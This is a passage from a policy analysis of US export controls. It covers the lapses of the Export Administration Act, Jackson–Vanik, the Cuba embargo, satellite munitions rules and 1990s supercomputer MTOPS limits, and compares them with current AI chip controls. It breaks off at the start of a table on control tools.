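The department's enforcement agents also lost their police powers when the Act lapsed, and had to become special deputy US marshals to regain them. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a drain on limited resources. It also identifies a diplomatic problem, because US officials were urging Russia, China and other countries to strengthen their export control laws while the United States had no current law of its own.

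Defendants and exporters challenged the government's authority in court. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research*, several defendants contested their convictions for sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a license during a lapse in the export control law in the 1970s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that the president had validly continued the controls under the older emergency law. Harris and Bialos considered the ruling strong support for using IEEPA in the same way.

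The lapses gave exporters one right, to have courts review licensing decisions under the ordinary standards for government agencies. The Act had barred such review for most of these decisions, but IEEPA did not. In 1984, in *Nuclear Pacific v. Department of Commerce*, a federal district court agreed to review the department's refusal to let a company sell lead glass windows to India. Harris and Bialos expected few companies to win such cases, because courts would still defer to the government on foreign policy.

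Confidentiality was another weak point. The 1979 Act protected information in license applications from public disclosure, but IEEPA had no explicit provision for this. A research group, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, sued for licensing data, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the government could withhold it. The controls survived these disputes, so the main harm was lost time and uncertainty.

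The missed chances to rewrite the law probably did more harm. The Act dated from the Cold War and was designed for a system in which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee whose members could block one another's exports. The allies dissolved CoCom in 1994 and replaced it with an arrangement that gave members no such veto, but US law still reflected the old system.

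The House passed a full rewrite of the law in July 1996, but the Senate only held a hearing. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another bill by 20 votes to 0, but several senators then stopped it over security concerns. The full Senate passed a similar bill in September 2001, by 85 votes to 14, with the Bush administration's support. One House committee had already added 35 amendments to its own version. Another committee made more changes to that version in March 2002, and it did not advance after that.

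These bills divided members who wanted to help US companies export from members who thought the controls were already too loose. The fallback made compromise less urgent because neither side had to fear that the controls would disappear if negotiations failed.

### Whether the sunset failed

The 1977 House committee wanted an expiry date so that Congress would review export controls regularly. The sunset failed by that standard, because controls continued for years without a vote on the law behind them. An expiry date did not produce the eventual rewrite either. Congress passed ECRA in the annual defense bill, when the 1979 Act had been out of force for almost 17 years.

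A more favorable reading is that the sunset gave Congress a clear warning, which Congress chose to ignore. An expiry date can bring a law back before legislators, but it cannot make them agree on what to do with it. Earlier renewals had sometimes led to real changes. Congress renewed the Export Control Act of 1949 seven times with few amendments, but in 1969 it replaced that law's near-embargo on the Soviet bloc with a less restrictive system. It rewrote the law again in 1979 and amended it further when renewing it in 1985.

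This second reading fits the years up to 1985 fairly well but is less convincing for the period after 1994, because a warning has little effect when the recipient can ignore it with almost no consequences. A lapse mainly burdened prosecutors, enforcement agents and the Commerce Department's lawyers. Members of Congress could leave the law expired and still tell voters that the controls were in force.

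The theoretical case for sunsets also depends on what happens after expiry. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, expiry makes bargaining easier because policy returns to the same fixed default each time. But under IEEPA the president chose which rules to keep, so a member of Congress who trusted the president on exports could gain by refusing to compromise.

The lapses are weaker evidence that sunsets cannot end unjustified controls. Most members wanted some form of export control throughout this period, so Congress might well have renewed the Act quickly if IEEPA had not been available. The fallback did clearly prevent a regular decision on how strict the controls should be and what limits the president should face.

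If a new chip law expired, BIS could reissue the same limits under ECRA, or the president could keep them in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA. Legislators who wanted the control to end on the chosen date would have to block both routes. An unrelated dispute, like the one over loans to South Africa, could then end a control that most of them still supported.

Harris and Bialos proposed that Congress let presidents continue the export rules during a lapse but forbid them to make material changes. This would have protected the limits in the 1979 Act, though it would have given Congress little reason to act sooner. A fallback that ended after six months would put more pressure on Congress. It would have covered the whole of the gaps in 1983 and the summer of 1994. In the other four cases, Congress would have had to pass a law within six months or let the controls end.

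## Embargoes and bans that outlasted their reasons

The Export Administration Act had an expiry date that presidents could get around. Three other US restrictions had no expiry date: the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made normal trade depend on free emigration; the embargo on Cuba; and a law that treated commercial satellites as munitions.

| | Jackson–Vanik, for Russia | Cuba embargo | Satellites as munitions |
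|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Soviet limits on emigration | Cuba's ties to the communist powers; since 1996, the lack of democracy | Leaks of rocket knowledge to China |
| When the reason weakened | 1991 to 1994 | 1991, for the first reason | By 2011, for most buyers outside China |
| Exit rule | An act of Congress, with temporary relief in the meantime | A new kind of government in Cuba, or an act of Congress | An act of Congress |
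| Main defenders | Members of Congress and activists who wanted leverage | Exile politicians, property claimants and the present administration | Members of Congress worried about China |
| Result | Congress ended it in 2012 | Still in force after 64 years | Congress allowed the reversal in 2013 |

### Jackson–Vanik and free emigration

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging citizens who wanted to emigrate for their education. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who hoped to move to Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a provision that became part of the Trade Act of 1974. Under it, a communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate, or charged them more than a token amount to leave, could not have normal US tariffs, US government export credits or a trade agreement.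 Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, notes that the Soviet Union had already stopped charging the fee by late 1972, though its wider limits on emigration remained.

A country could get relief in two ways. The president could report to Congress twice a year that the country fully complied, or he could waive the requirement for a year at a time if he had assurances about emigration and thought the waiver would promote it. Congress could cancel either kind of relief by joint resolution, and the higher tariffs would return if the president did nothing. Only Congress could release a country from the amendment permanently.

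Russia received a waiver in April 1992, and President Clinton found in September 1994 that it complied. Officials then had to repeat the finding every six months, about 36 times, until Congress released Russia in December 2012. Renewals could become so routine that, as Pregelj reports, officials apparently forgot to renew Belarus's waiver in 2001 and had to issue a new one.

The delay was not due to a dispute about emigration. According to a statement that Carnegie Council reproduces, US and Russian leaders and American Jewish organizations had agreed since October 2001 to seek Russia's "graduation" from the amendment. Korey's *Jackson-Vanik* describes Congress as moving to end the restriction in the spring of 2002. Pregelj suggests that Congress kept the amendment because it wanted some control over trade with the countries concerned. The amendment's defenders also valued it as a symbol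 of freedom and democracy, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations*.

Russia's entry into the WTO in 2012 made further delay costly for US exporters. WTO members must give one another normal tariffs unconditionally. A member that cannot do so may opt out of its obligations to a newcomer, but it then loses the newcomer's tariff cuts. US exporters would have missed concessions that their foreign competitors received. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (2012) records that senators introduced a bipartisan bill that June to release Russia from the amendment.

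The law that President Obama signed in December also contained the Magnitsky Act, which provided for visa bans and asset freezes against Russians involved in the death in custody of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky or in other serious abuses. Ten years earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2002) had urged President Bush to use Russia's release to draw attention to continuing human rights violations there. Congress went further and replaced a restriction whose condition Russia had met with a new one aimed at different conduct.

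Eight countries remain under the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have normal tariffs because the president certifies that they comply. Turkmenistan has normal tariffs through a waiver, and Belarus, Cuba and North Korea do not have them. Successive administrations have certified Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan since 1997, and much of their Jewish populations has emigrated, yet bills to release these three countries from the amendment have failed to leave committee for more than 20 years.

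Hardly anyone in Washington now defends the amendment's use against these countries. 24.KG's *White House to support lifting trade restrictions with Central Asia* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in early 2026 that the administration supported repeal for Central Asia. At a House hearing in February, a Democratic congressman and a State Department official both called the amendment a Cold War relic, according to IANS's *US eyes Cold War trade repeal in Central Asia*. But Jeff Ehrlich, who runs the American Chamber of Commerce in Kazakhstan, said in Fakti.bg's *The US cannot lift trade restrictions with Kazakhstan imposed during the USSR* that there was still "no critical mass in Congress to repeal it." In October, Azattyk Asia, a Russian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, asked why years of discussion had not led to repeal.

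### The Cuba embargo

Congress authorized a total embargo on Cuba in 1961 but left the decision to the president. President Kennedy imposed it in February 1962, citing Cuba's alignment with the communist powers. A later president could have lifted it in the same way.

The alliance that Kennedy had cited ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. President Clinton eased some restrictions in 1995. In February 1996 Cuba shot down two US civilian aircraft, and the next month Clinton signed the Helms–Burton Act, which wrote the embargo into law. The president can now suspend it only after determining that a "transition government" holds power in Cuba, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cuba Sanctions* (2015). The president must end it once Cuba has a democratically elected government. Congress can cancel a suspension by joint resolution.

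Under the US Code (*22 U.S.C. § 6065*), a transition government in Cuba must have legalized all political activity, freed all political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised internationally observed elections within 18 months. It cannot include Fidel or Raúl Castro. The president must also consider whether it is taking steps to return or pay for property confiscated from US citizens, whether it has handed over people wanted for crimes in the United States, and whether it has admitted human rights monitors. To count as democratically elected, a government must meet the transition requirements and others, including free elections.

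None of these conditions concerns the Soviet alliance. Some members of Congress later wanted to make the list stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill in the Congress that began in 2005 would have tied the end of the embargo to the extradition of fugitives. This would have turned one of the factors into a requirement.

President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and eased the embargo regulations five times, but he acknowledged that he had no authority to lift the embargo itself, according to a later edition of *Cuba Sanctions*. The first Trump administration reversed much of the easing. Presidents of both parties have changed how strict the embargo is, but its legal core has stayed in place.

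One part of the embargo does come up for renewal each year. Its regulations were originally based on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. When Congress limited that act to wartime in 1977, it let existing programs continue as long as the president found each year that this was in the national interest. President Trump signed the latest finding on August 20, 2026, and it runs to September 14, 2027, according to *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year* (Colon, 2026). *El canciller cubano califica de "política genocida" la renovación del embargo* (14ymedio, 2026) points out that all his predecessors had given the same reason. Obama gave it while he was asking Congress to end the embargo.

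The finding requires no evidence about Cuba's conduct or the embargo's effects. Missing the deadline would probably not end the embargo, because the Helms–Burton Act separately keeps it in force.

In 2026 the United States put much more pressure on Cuba. Trump declared a new emergency over Cuba in January and threatened tariffs on any country that supplied it with oil. An order in May allowed sanctions on key sectors of Cuba's economy and on foreign banks that handle significant business for sanctioned people or companies. New regulations implementing the order took effect on September 30, according to the Legal 500's *OFAC Issues New Cuba Sanctions Program And Amends The CACR* (2026). On November 5 the administration extended the campaign to electronics, manufacturing, shipping and technology, and penalized two Chinese suppliers, according to Amiri's *US escalates economic campaign against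 Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* (2026). A week earlier, the UN General Assembly had condemned the embargo for the 34th year, though some countries voted against the resolution or abstained for the first time.

Cuba's foreign minister said in June that talks with the US had stalled, after Cuba had approved a series of free-market reforms (ABC News, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, 2026). In late November the US embassy demanded the release of all political prisoners, one of the conditions in Helms–Burton. A human rights group counted 1,353 political prisoners at the end of October, the highest number it had recorded (The Rio Times, *US Demands Cuba Free Political Prisoners*, 2026).

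The embargo on Cuba has outlasted its first reason but not the one in Helms–Burton, because Cuba is still a one-party state. The stronger criticism is that 64 years of pressure have not changed that. Helms–Burton provides for ending the embargo only if it succeeds. A chip control that Congress could lift only after the United States had won the AI race would have the same flaw, since the condition would never be met if the forecast behind the control was wrong.

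### Satellites on the munitions list

The State Department licenses exports of weapons on its munitions list under stricter rules than the Commerce Department applies to civilian goods with military uses. Presidential decisions in 1992 and 1996 moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

In the mid-1990s two US companies, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets carrying the companies' satellites. A congressional inquiry found that the companies had passed on technical information without the required State Department licenses. In 1998 Congress ordered all commercial satellites back onto the munitions list by March 1999 and took away the president's power to move them off it again. Commercial satellites became the only civilian goods with military uses that the law required the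 government to treat as weapons.

The remedy did not match the violations well. *The Myth of ITAR Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket. (ITAR is the set of regulations that governs the munitions list.) The State Department had controlled rocket technology all along, so officials could already punish the companies for sharing it.

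US companies lost a large part of the market soon afterward. According to The Space Review, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83% before 1999 and 50% after. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* gives a similar fall in their share of orders for communications satellites, from about 80% in the late 1990s to about 50% in 2000. An opinion article in Breaking Defense cites a steeper decline, from about 70% to under 30% by 2008, but that figure covers all space commerce, so it can't be used to extend the satellite figures to 2008.

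It is less clear how much of the fall the rule caused. The Space Review says that export controls played a significant part but were not the only cause. Buyers order few large satellites each year, so shares can swing widely. If they ordered 25 in a year, for example, a fall in the US share from 80% to 50% would mean only seven or eight fewer orders for US companies. The euro was also very weak against the dollar in 2000, which made European satellites cheaper.

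Chinese customers provide the most direct evidence. The Space Review reports that after the change, Chinese operators bought European satellites and none that were subject to US export rules. This accounts for only part of the decline, since most customers were outside China. A better test would compare US sales to customers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets with US sales to customers who did not. If the rule was the main cause, sales to the first group should have fallen much further.

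Reversing the rule took several years after the government began to doubt it. In the 2010 defense act, Congress asked the State and Defense Departments to study the risks. Their preliminary report concluded in May 2011 that communications satellites could conditionally leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The final report followed in April 2012. Obama signed the repeal on January 2, 2013, and the two departments proposed new rules that May, according to the Office of Space Commerce. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, about 15 years after leaving it.

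The 2013 act kept a ban on exporting the satellites to China, which had been the original concern, but ended a rule that had applied the same strict treatment to sales to allies.

### What kept the restrictions in place

Congress repeatedly brought new issues into decisions about ending restrictions. The operative parts of Jackson–Vanik concern only emigration, but Pregelj shows that members who tried to cancel China's yearly waiver cited religious freedom, forced labor, the trade deficit, weapons sales and the exchange rate. A country can meet the written condition and still face opposition on grounds the law doesn't mention. Helms–Burton went further by writing such issues into its conditions for ending the embargo.

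Waivers also reduced the pressure for repeal. Russian goods paid the same tariffs under temporary relief as they would have under permanent status, so few companies had much reason to lobby. In an invented example, a campaign for repeal costs exporters 150, has a 50% chance of success and would end the restriction five years early. If the restriction costs them 100 a year, the expected benefit is 250, so the campaign is worth running. If a waiver cuts that cost to 5 a year, the expected benefit is only 12.5. The campaign is worth running only if the restriction costs more than 60 a year. Russia's WTO entry changed the calculation in roughly this way, by raising the restriction's cost to exporters.

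This explanation fits Kazakhstan too. It joined the WTO in 2015, but the United States sold it only about $1.1 billion of goods in 2022, and its temporary relief has never been in serious danger. The explanation fits China less well. The yearly threat to China's low tariffs had a measurable cost, and US companies that traded with China had much more at stake. Congress released China in 2002, although no president had ever found that China fully complied.

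Exceptions to the Cuba embargo work in a similar way. US companies sold $1.1 billion of goods to the island in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (2026). Companies that can already sell there have less reason to spend money fighting the rest of the embargo.

Satellite makers had no comparable relief, and the rule hurt them every year. It mostly helped their European competitors, who had no representation in Congress. In Coate and Morris's model, a policy lasts when it creates domestic companies that depend on it. The satellite rule created few such companies, which may be why Congress ended it while the Cuba embargo survived. The embargo's defenders include exiles with claims to confiscated property. Saltman and Zegarra (2026), in *The $9 billion issue at the heart of US-Cuba tensions*, interviewed the president of an association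 of Cuban sugar mill owners, who grew up in Miami and has never been to Cuba.

Finally, statutes prevented presidents from acting when they or their agencies had changed their minds. Obama could not lift the embargo, and the State and Defense Departments could not move satellites on their own authority. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the satellite law, now calls it a mistake for this reason in Townhall and uses it to argue against the chip bills of 2026. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, cites the law as a precedent for one of those bills.

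Congress removed this discretion because presidents had loosened satellite controls twice in four years, and many members believed that China had benefited. A statute prevents a president from giving up a control too easily, but it also makes the control harder to change when new evidence appears. The second effect may matter more for a chip limit that depends on a forecast, because the forecast is likely to change before Congress amends the law.

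### Whether the restrictions had found new uses

Defenders of a long-lived restriction can argue that its original reason is the wrong test, because the law may have acquired a new purpose or the government may be able to trade its removal for something valuable. Repealing Jackson–Vanik, for example, would remove an option that two human rights groups wanted to use in 2020, when they urged senators to press the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan under the law because of the country's worsening record.

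Leverage of this kind depends on a believable threat, and for Central Asia the threat is weak. By 2005 nobody in Congress had tried to overturn a finding that a country complied with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and Pregelj thought it very unlikely that any Central Asian country would lose normal tariffs. The United States can also punish a country after releasing it from the amendment. It released Russia in 2012 and suspended its permanent trade status in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

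The Cuba embargo is easier to defend as a bargaining tool, since Havana announced in March 2026 that it would free 51 prisoners and approved economic reforms before the talks stalled. But both steps came after the United States moved in January to cut off Cuba's oil, so they are weak evidence that the embargo, in place since 1962, provides leverage. The president also cannot lift the embargo in exchange for less than Helms–Burton requires. He can offer only what he controls, such as licenses and relief from the sanctions he imposed himself.

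A fair test of a restriction's new purpose is whether legislators would adopt the restriction for that purpose today. The ban on exporting satellites to China passes this test, because Congress chose to keep it in 2013. Jackson–Vanik's use against Kazakhstan almost certainly fails it. The Cuba embargo is harder to judge, because the current administration wants more pressure on Cuba, but Congress has not had to vote on whether the embargo is the right way to apply it.

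### The danger of choosing famous cases

Jackson–Vanik, the Cuba embargo and the satellite rule are well known because they lasted, so they make persistence look more common than it is. Attia and Grauvogel found that about 85% of sanctions had ended by 2018, which is a better guide to the typical case.

Jackson–Vanik's history gives a fairer sample. Pregelj lists 17 countries that presidents had found compliant by 2005. Congress released eight of them within four years of the finding.

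| Country | Found compliant | Released from the amendment | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | October 1991 | April 1992 | 0.5 |
| Romania | May 1995 | November 1996 | 1.5 |
| Hungary | October 1989 | April 1992 | 2.5 |
| Kyrgyzstan | December 1997 | June 2000 | 2.6 |
| Armenia | June 1997 | January 2005 | 7.6 |
| Russia | September 1994 | December 2012 | 18 |
| Kazakhstan | December 1997 | Not yet | Almost 29 so far |

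All these countries faced the same exit rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why Czechoslovakia waited six months and Kazakhstan is still waiting. Congress was eager to welcome the new democracies of central Europe but had other quarrels with Russia. Joining the WTO helped some countries but was not enough for Kazakhstan or Tajikistan. An exit that requires a vote in Congress seems to happen faster when members have a positive reason to hold the vote than when they merely have no reason to refuse.

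Restrictions can also end too soon, and a list of long-lived ones omits those cases. Congress passed sanctions on Russia along with the Iran renewal, but Trump waived them indefinitely in October 2026, two days before most were to take effect, according to the Associated Press article *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026). The war in Ukraine, the reason for the sanctions, had not ended.

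## Computer export limits that were raised with the technology

US controls on powerful computers had no end date of their own, but presidents loosened them repeatedly. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven changes between 1993 and January 2002. Together, these changes raised the main limit nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). These controls are the closest precedent for the AI chip controls, because the need for a license depended on a computing-power threshold that ordinary products kept passing.

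### How the limits worked

The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like today's TPP score for AI chips, an MTOPS score depended on both a machine's speed and the length of the numbers it worked on. The score was the hardware's theoretical maximum, so a computer could run a particular program much more slowly.

The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, began coordinating their export controls in 1984 with a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground*, published that year, called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested an index instead. The two governments kept fixed limits and revised them one at a time.

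From January 1996 the US limit also depended on the destination. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe four tiers of countries:

- **Tier 1** included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, which could buy any computer without a license.
- **Tier 2** included South America and South Korea, where sales above 10,000 MTOPS needed a license.
- **Tier 3** had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
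- **Tier 4** included Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

The two limits for tier 3 worked only if sellers could tell civilian buyers from military ones. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. Russia evaded the rules to get 16 IBM computers for the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The US government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in 2000.

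The next table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, or its nearest equivalent before the tiers existed.

| Announced | New limit (MTOPS) | In full effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | 1,500 | February 1994 | Agreement with Japan, after the US had sought 2,000 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | January 1996 | A study of which computers the government could still control |
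| July 1999 | 12,300 | February 2000 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | August 2000 | Industry forecasts of new mass-market chips |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 | Eight-chip computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 | President Clinton's view that no meaningful standard remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | 32-chip servers expected in early 2002 |

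The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, and then presidents announced five increases in 30 months. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many ordinary office machines would have exceeded the 1996 limit.

### The waiting period

Congress tried to slow these increases through the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

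The president could raise this notice level but had to justify the change in a report to Congress. The report had to cover the availability of similar computers from other countries, all potential military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on US security. The new level took effect only after 180 days, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000.

The wait applied only to the notice level. In August 2000 Clinton raised the licensing limit for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. Until then, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China still had to give notice and see whether an agency objected.

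Figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) show how far technology could move during that wait. In August the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 by the fall, an increase of roughly 50% to 100%. At the start of the wait, a computer needed four or five of the fastest chips to exceed the notice level. It would need only three of the new chips, and a machine with four would score about 24,000, nearly twice the notice level.

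If chip performance rises by 50% to 100% over 180 days at a steady rate, it rises by about 14% to 26% over 60 days. Cutting the wait from 180 days to 60 therefore removed most of the problem. The 60-day wait was first used in 2001. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Export*, Clinton sent his report on January 19 and the new notice level took effect on March 20.

The wait may also explain why officials relied on forecasts to revise the limit. A limit based on computers already on sale could be out of date before it took effect, so the president's reports in 2000 used industry predictions for the next six months.

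### When a limit is worth having

The 1996 limits drew on a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). *Building on the Basics* argued that computer controls made sense only if some important military uses required powerful computers, some countries of concern were capable of pursuing those uses, and the government was able to control the computers.

These conditions set a range for the limit. The lower end is the performance of the most powerful computer that the government cannot control because it is sold in large numbers through many channels. The upper end is the lowest performance that important military uses require. A limit below this range burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and a limit above it allows some of the military uses that the policy is meant to prevent.

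Goodman and colleagues put the lower end of the range for a useful limit at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and projected how it would rise. They found one group of military uses, mostly in weapons research and design, that began at around 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at around 10,000. A useful limit in 1995 could therefore fall between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS for the first group, and between about 4,200 and 10,000 for the second.

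| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | Before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | 4,200 | 4,800 | 7,600 | Over 16,000 |
| Room below the uses at 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,200 | None | None |
| Room below the uses at 10,000 | 5,800 | 5,200 | 2,400 | None |

In 1996 the government could enforce a limit of 6,000 MTOPS and still keep buyers from the first group of uses. By 1997 no limit could do both, because buyers could freely get computers rated at 7,600 MTOPS, more than those uses needed. A limit of 9,000 MTOPS could still keep buyers from the second group of uses, but if growth stayed steady, it would stop doing so during 1998.

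By this test, the separate 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was already too low to enforce when it took effect. Officials could still use it to spot suspicious sales.

The gap can also narrow when its upper limit falls, because better software lets engineers do the same job on a weaker machine. New military uses that need more computing power can widen it again. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year.

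In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged that the controls were still viable but that the case for them was "much weaker than in the past." They found it increasingly hard to identify a use that strongly met all three conditions.

The test was better at showing what the government could control than what it needed to control. The researchers asked US security agencies which countries could use powerful computers for which military purposes, and received few answers. They knew a good deal about the computers that American weapons designers used, but much less about what Chinese or Russian designers could do with the same machines.

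### How clusters defeated the measure

An MTOPS limit applied to each computer separately, but buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that shared a large job. GAO reported in December 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for China was 28,000. In theory, 20 computers of 3,500 MTOPS each would reach that total, and none would need a license.

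MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on the speed of the chip's internal clock and left out the time the computer took to fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the calculated score by a factor of two.

Officials disagreed about how much clusters weakened the controls. Staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that China and India had the skills to build clusters but that running one was harder than building it. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of large US computers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, and noted that US weapons laboratories were adopting them too.

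GAO used clusters to support two different arguments. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. In 2002 it objected to a higher limit because countries such as China would no longer have to struggle with clusters. The two positions are consistent if controls make computing power harder and slower to get without blocking it altogether. In that case, a limit becomes less useful as clusters become easier to run.

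GAO also criticized presidents for raising the limits without the security analysis that the 1998 act required. The August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. At least 47 of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that Clinton was opening to civilian buyers. The report did not discuss what Russia or China might gain from any of these uses.

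The report for the 2002 increase had similar gaps. Defense officials told GAO they had based the limit on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. GAO noted that computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. This figure was a good reason to study the increase, but it does not show how many of those needs fell between the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS and the new one.

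### What made presidents raise the limits

The 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies in August 2001. Industry representatives told officials that 32-chip servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies that would make them. When GAO checked in May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a machine. The Commerce Department had not formally studied what foreign companies could supply.

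Commerce replied that the letter was not the only cause. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country group that replaced CoCom, also wanted to end controls on computers. But few sales were at stake. In 2001 the department received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15.

Faster chips explain only part of the increase from 28,000 to 190,000. Officials had set the earlier limit just above an eight-chip computer that would score 26,000, or 3,250 per chip. The 32-chip server would score close to 190,000, or about 5,900 per chip, which is about 1.8 times as much. The remaining factor of four came from the officials' decision that exports of a machine with 32 chips instead of eight could not be controlled.

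These increases are good evidence that export restrictions can loosen, but weaker evidence that planned reviews work. The Commerce Department had promised yearly reviews in 1990, and it described the 1998 study as part of Clinton's 1993 decision to assess computer controls periodically. But Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure had built up. The limit did not rise until more than a year after the 1998 study.

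As computers improved, a fixed limit caught more ordinary products each year, so more companies had a reason to push for change. By contrast, waivers had reduced the pressure to change Jackson–Vanik. The disadvantage of relying on company pressure was that presidents acted when companies complained and relied on those companies' forecasts. The 1998 act required other evidence, but increases in the limit took effect even when GAO found that this evidence was missing.

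### Replacing MTOPS

Changing the measure took longer than raising the limit. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies all recommended dropping MTOPS. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he kept them because the 1998 act required them. The act also specified MTOPS, which the Commerce Department later gave as one reason the United States had opposed a European Union proposal to abolish the measure. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

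The limits kept rising under the old measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the United States adopted 190,000 MTOPS as its general control level in December 2003, after the Wassenaar Arrangement revised its own list.

Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in place of MTOPS in 2006. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. In June 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the president's justification for the control level again fell short of the 1998 act's requirements.

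Critics had warned that another measure of speed would not solve the problem of clusters. The measure was also based on 64-bit arithmetic because scientific and weapons computing needed it. AI chips do much of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a limit designed for nuclear simulations would be a poor measure of how useful a chip is for AI.

### Where AI chips differ

Makers of powerful computers were also concentrated in the 1990s. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market and that US makers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. The few foreign competitors GAO identified were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar export controls.

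In the 1990s, the parts for a cluster were ordinary chips that companies sold in the tens of thousands each month for everyday computers. Advanced AI chips are more specialized, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of those designed outside China. A government that controls exports of these chips controls the parts of a cluster as well as the finished machine. The hardware that governments can't control should therefore stay less powerful for longer than it did in the 1990s.

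Concentration also means that fewer governments have to agree. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, other Wassenaar members kept theirs at 28,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes more recent US attempts to coordinate controls with small groups of like-minded countries.

Buyers can still get around any limit on single chips by clustering more chips that fall below it, and developers already train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. China can also improve its own chips. Industry pressure is likely to be stronger than it was in 2001, because that year's 16 license applications were for a tiny market compared with the AI chip shipments that the government has recently approved for Chinese companies.

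The upper end of the range is harder to find for AI. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers for the weakest computer they could use to design a submarine. For AI, the required computing power depends on which future capability matters and how efficiently developers can reach it, so officials would have to set the upper end from a forecast.

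## How AI chip controls have been changed since 2022

In the late 1990s, a president who wanted to raise the notice level for computers had to justify the change in a report to Congress and then wait for it to take effect. Changes to AI chip controls require no comparable step. US law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports of advanced chips without input from Congress, according to a December 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. The government has made at least 13 significant changes to the controls since 2022, some stricter and some looser, and has rarely had to publish evidence for them.

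### Six tools and their defaults

BIS can change a control in at least six ways, all now based on ECRA or the regulations BIS issues under it.

| Tool | Takes effect | Lasts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
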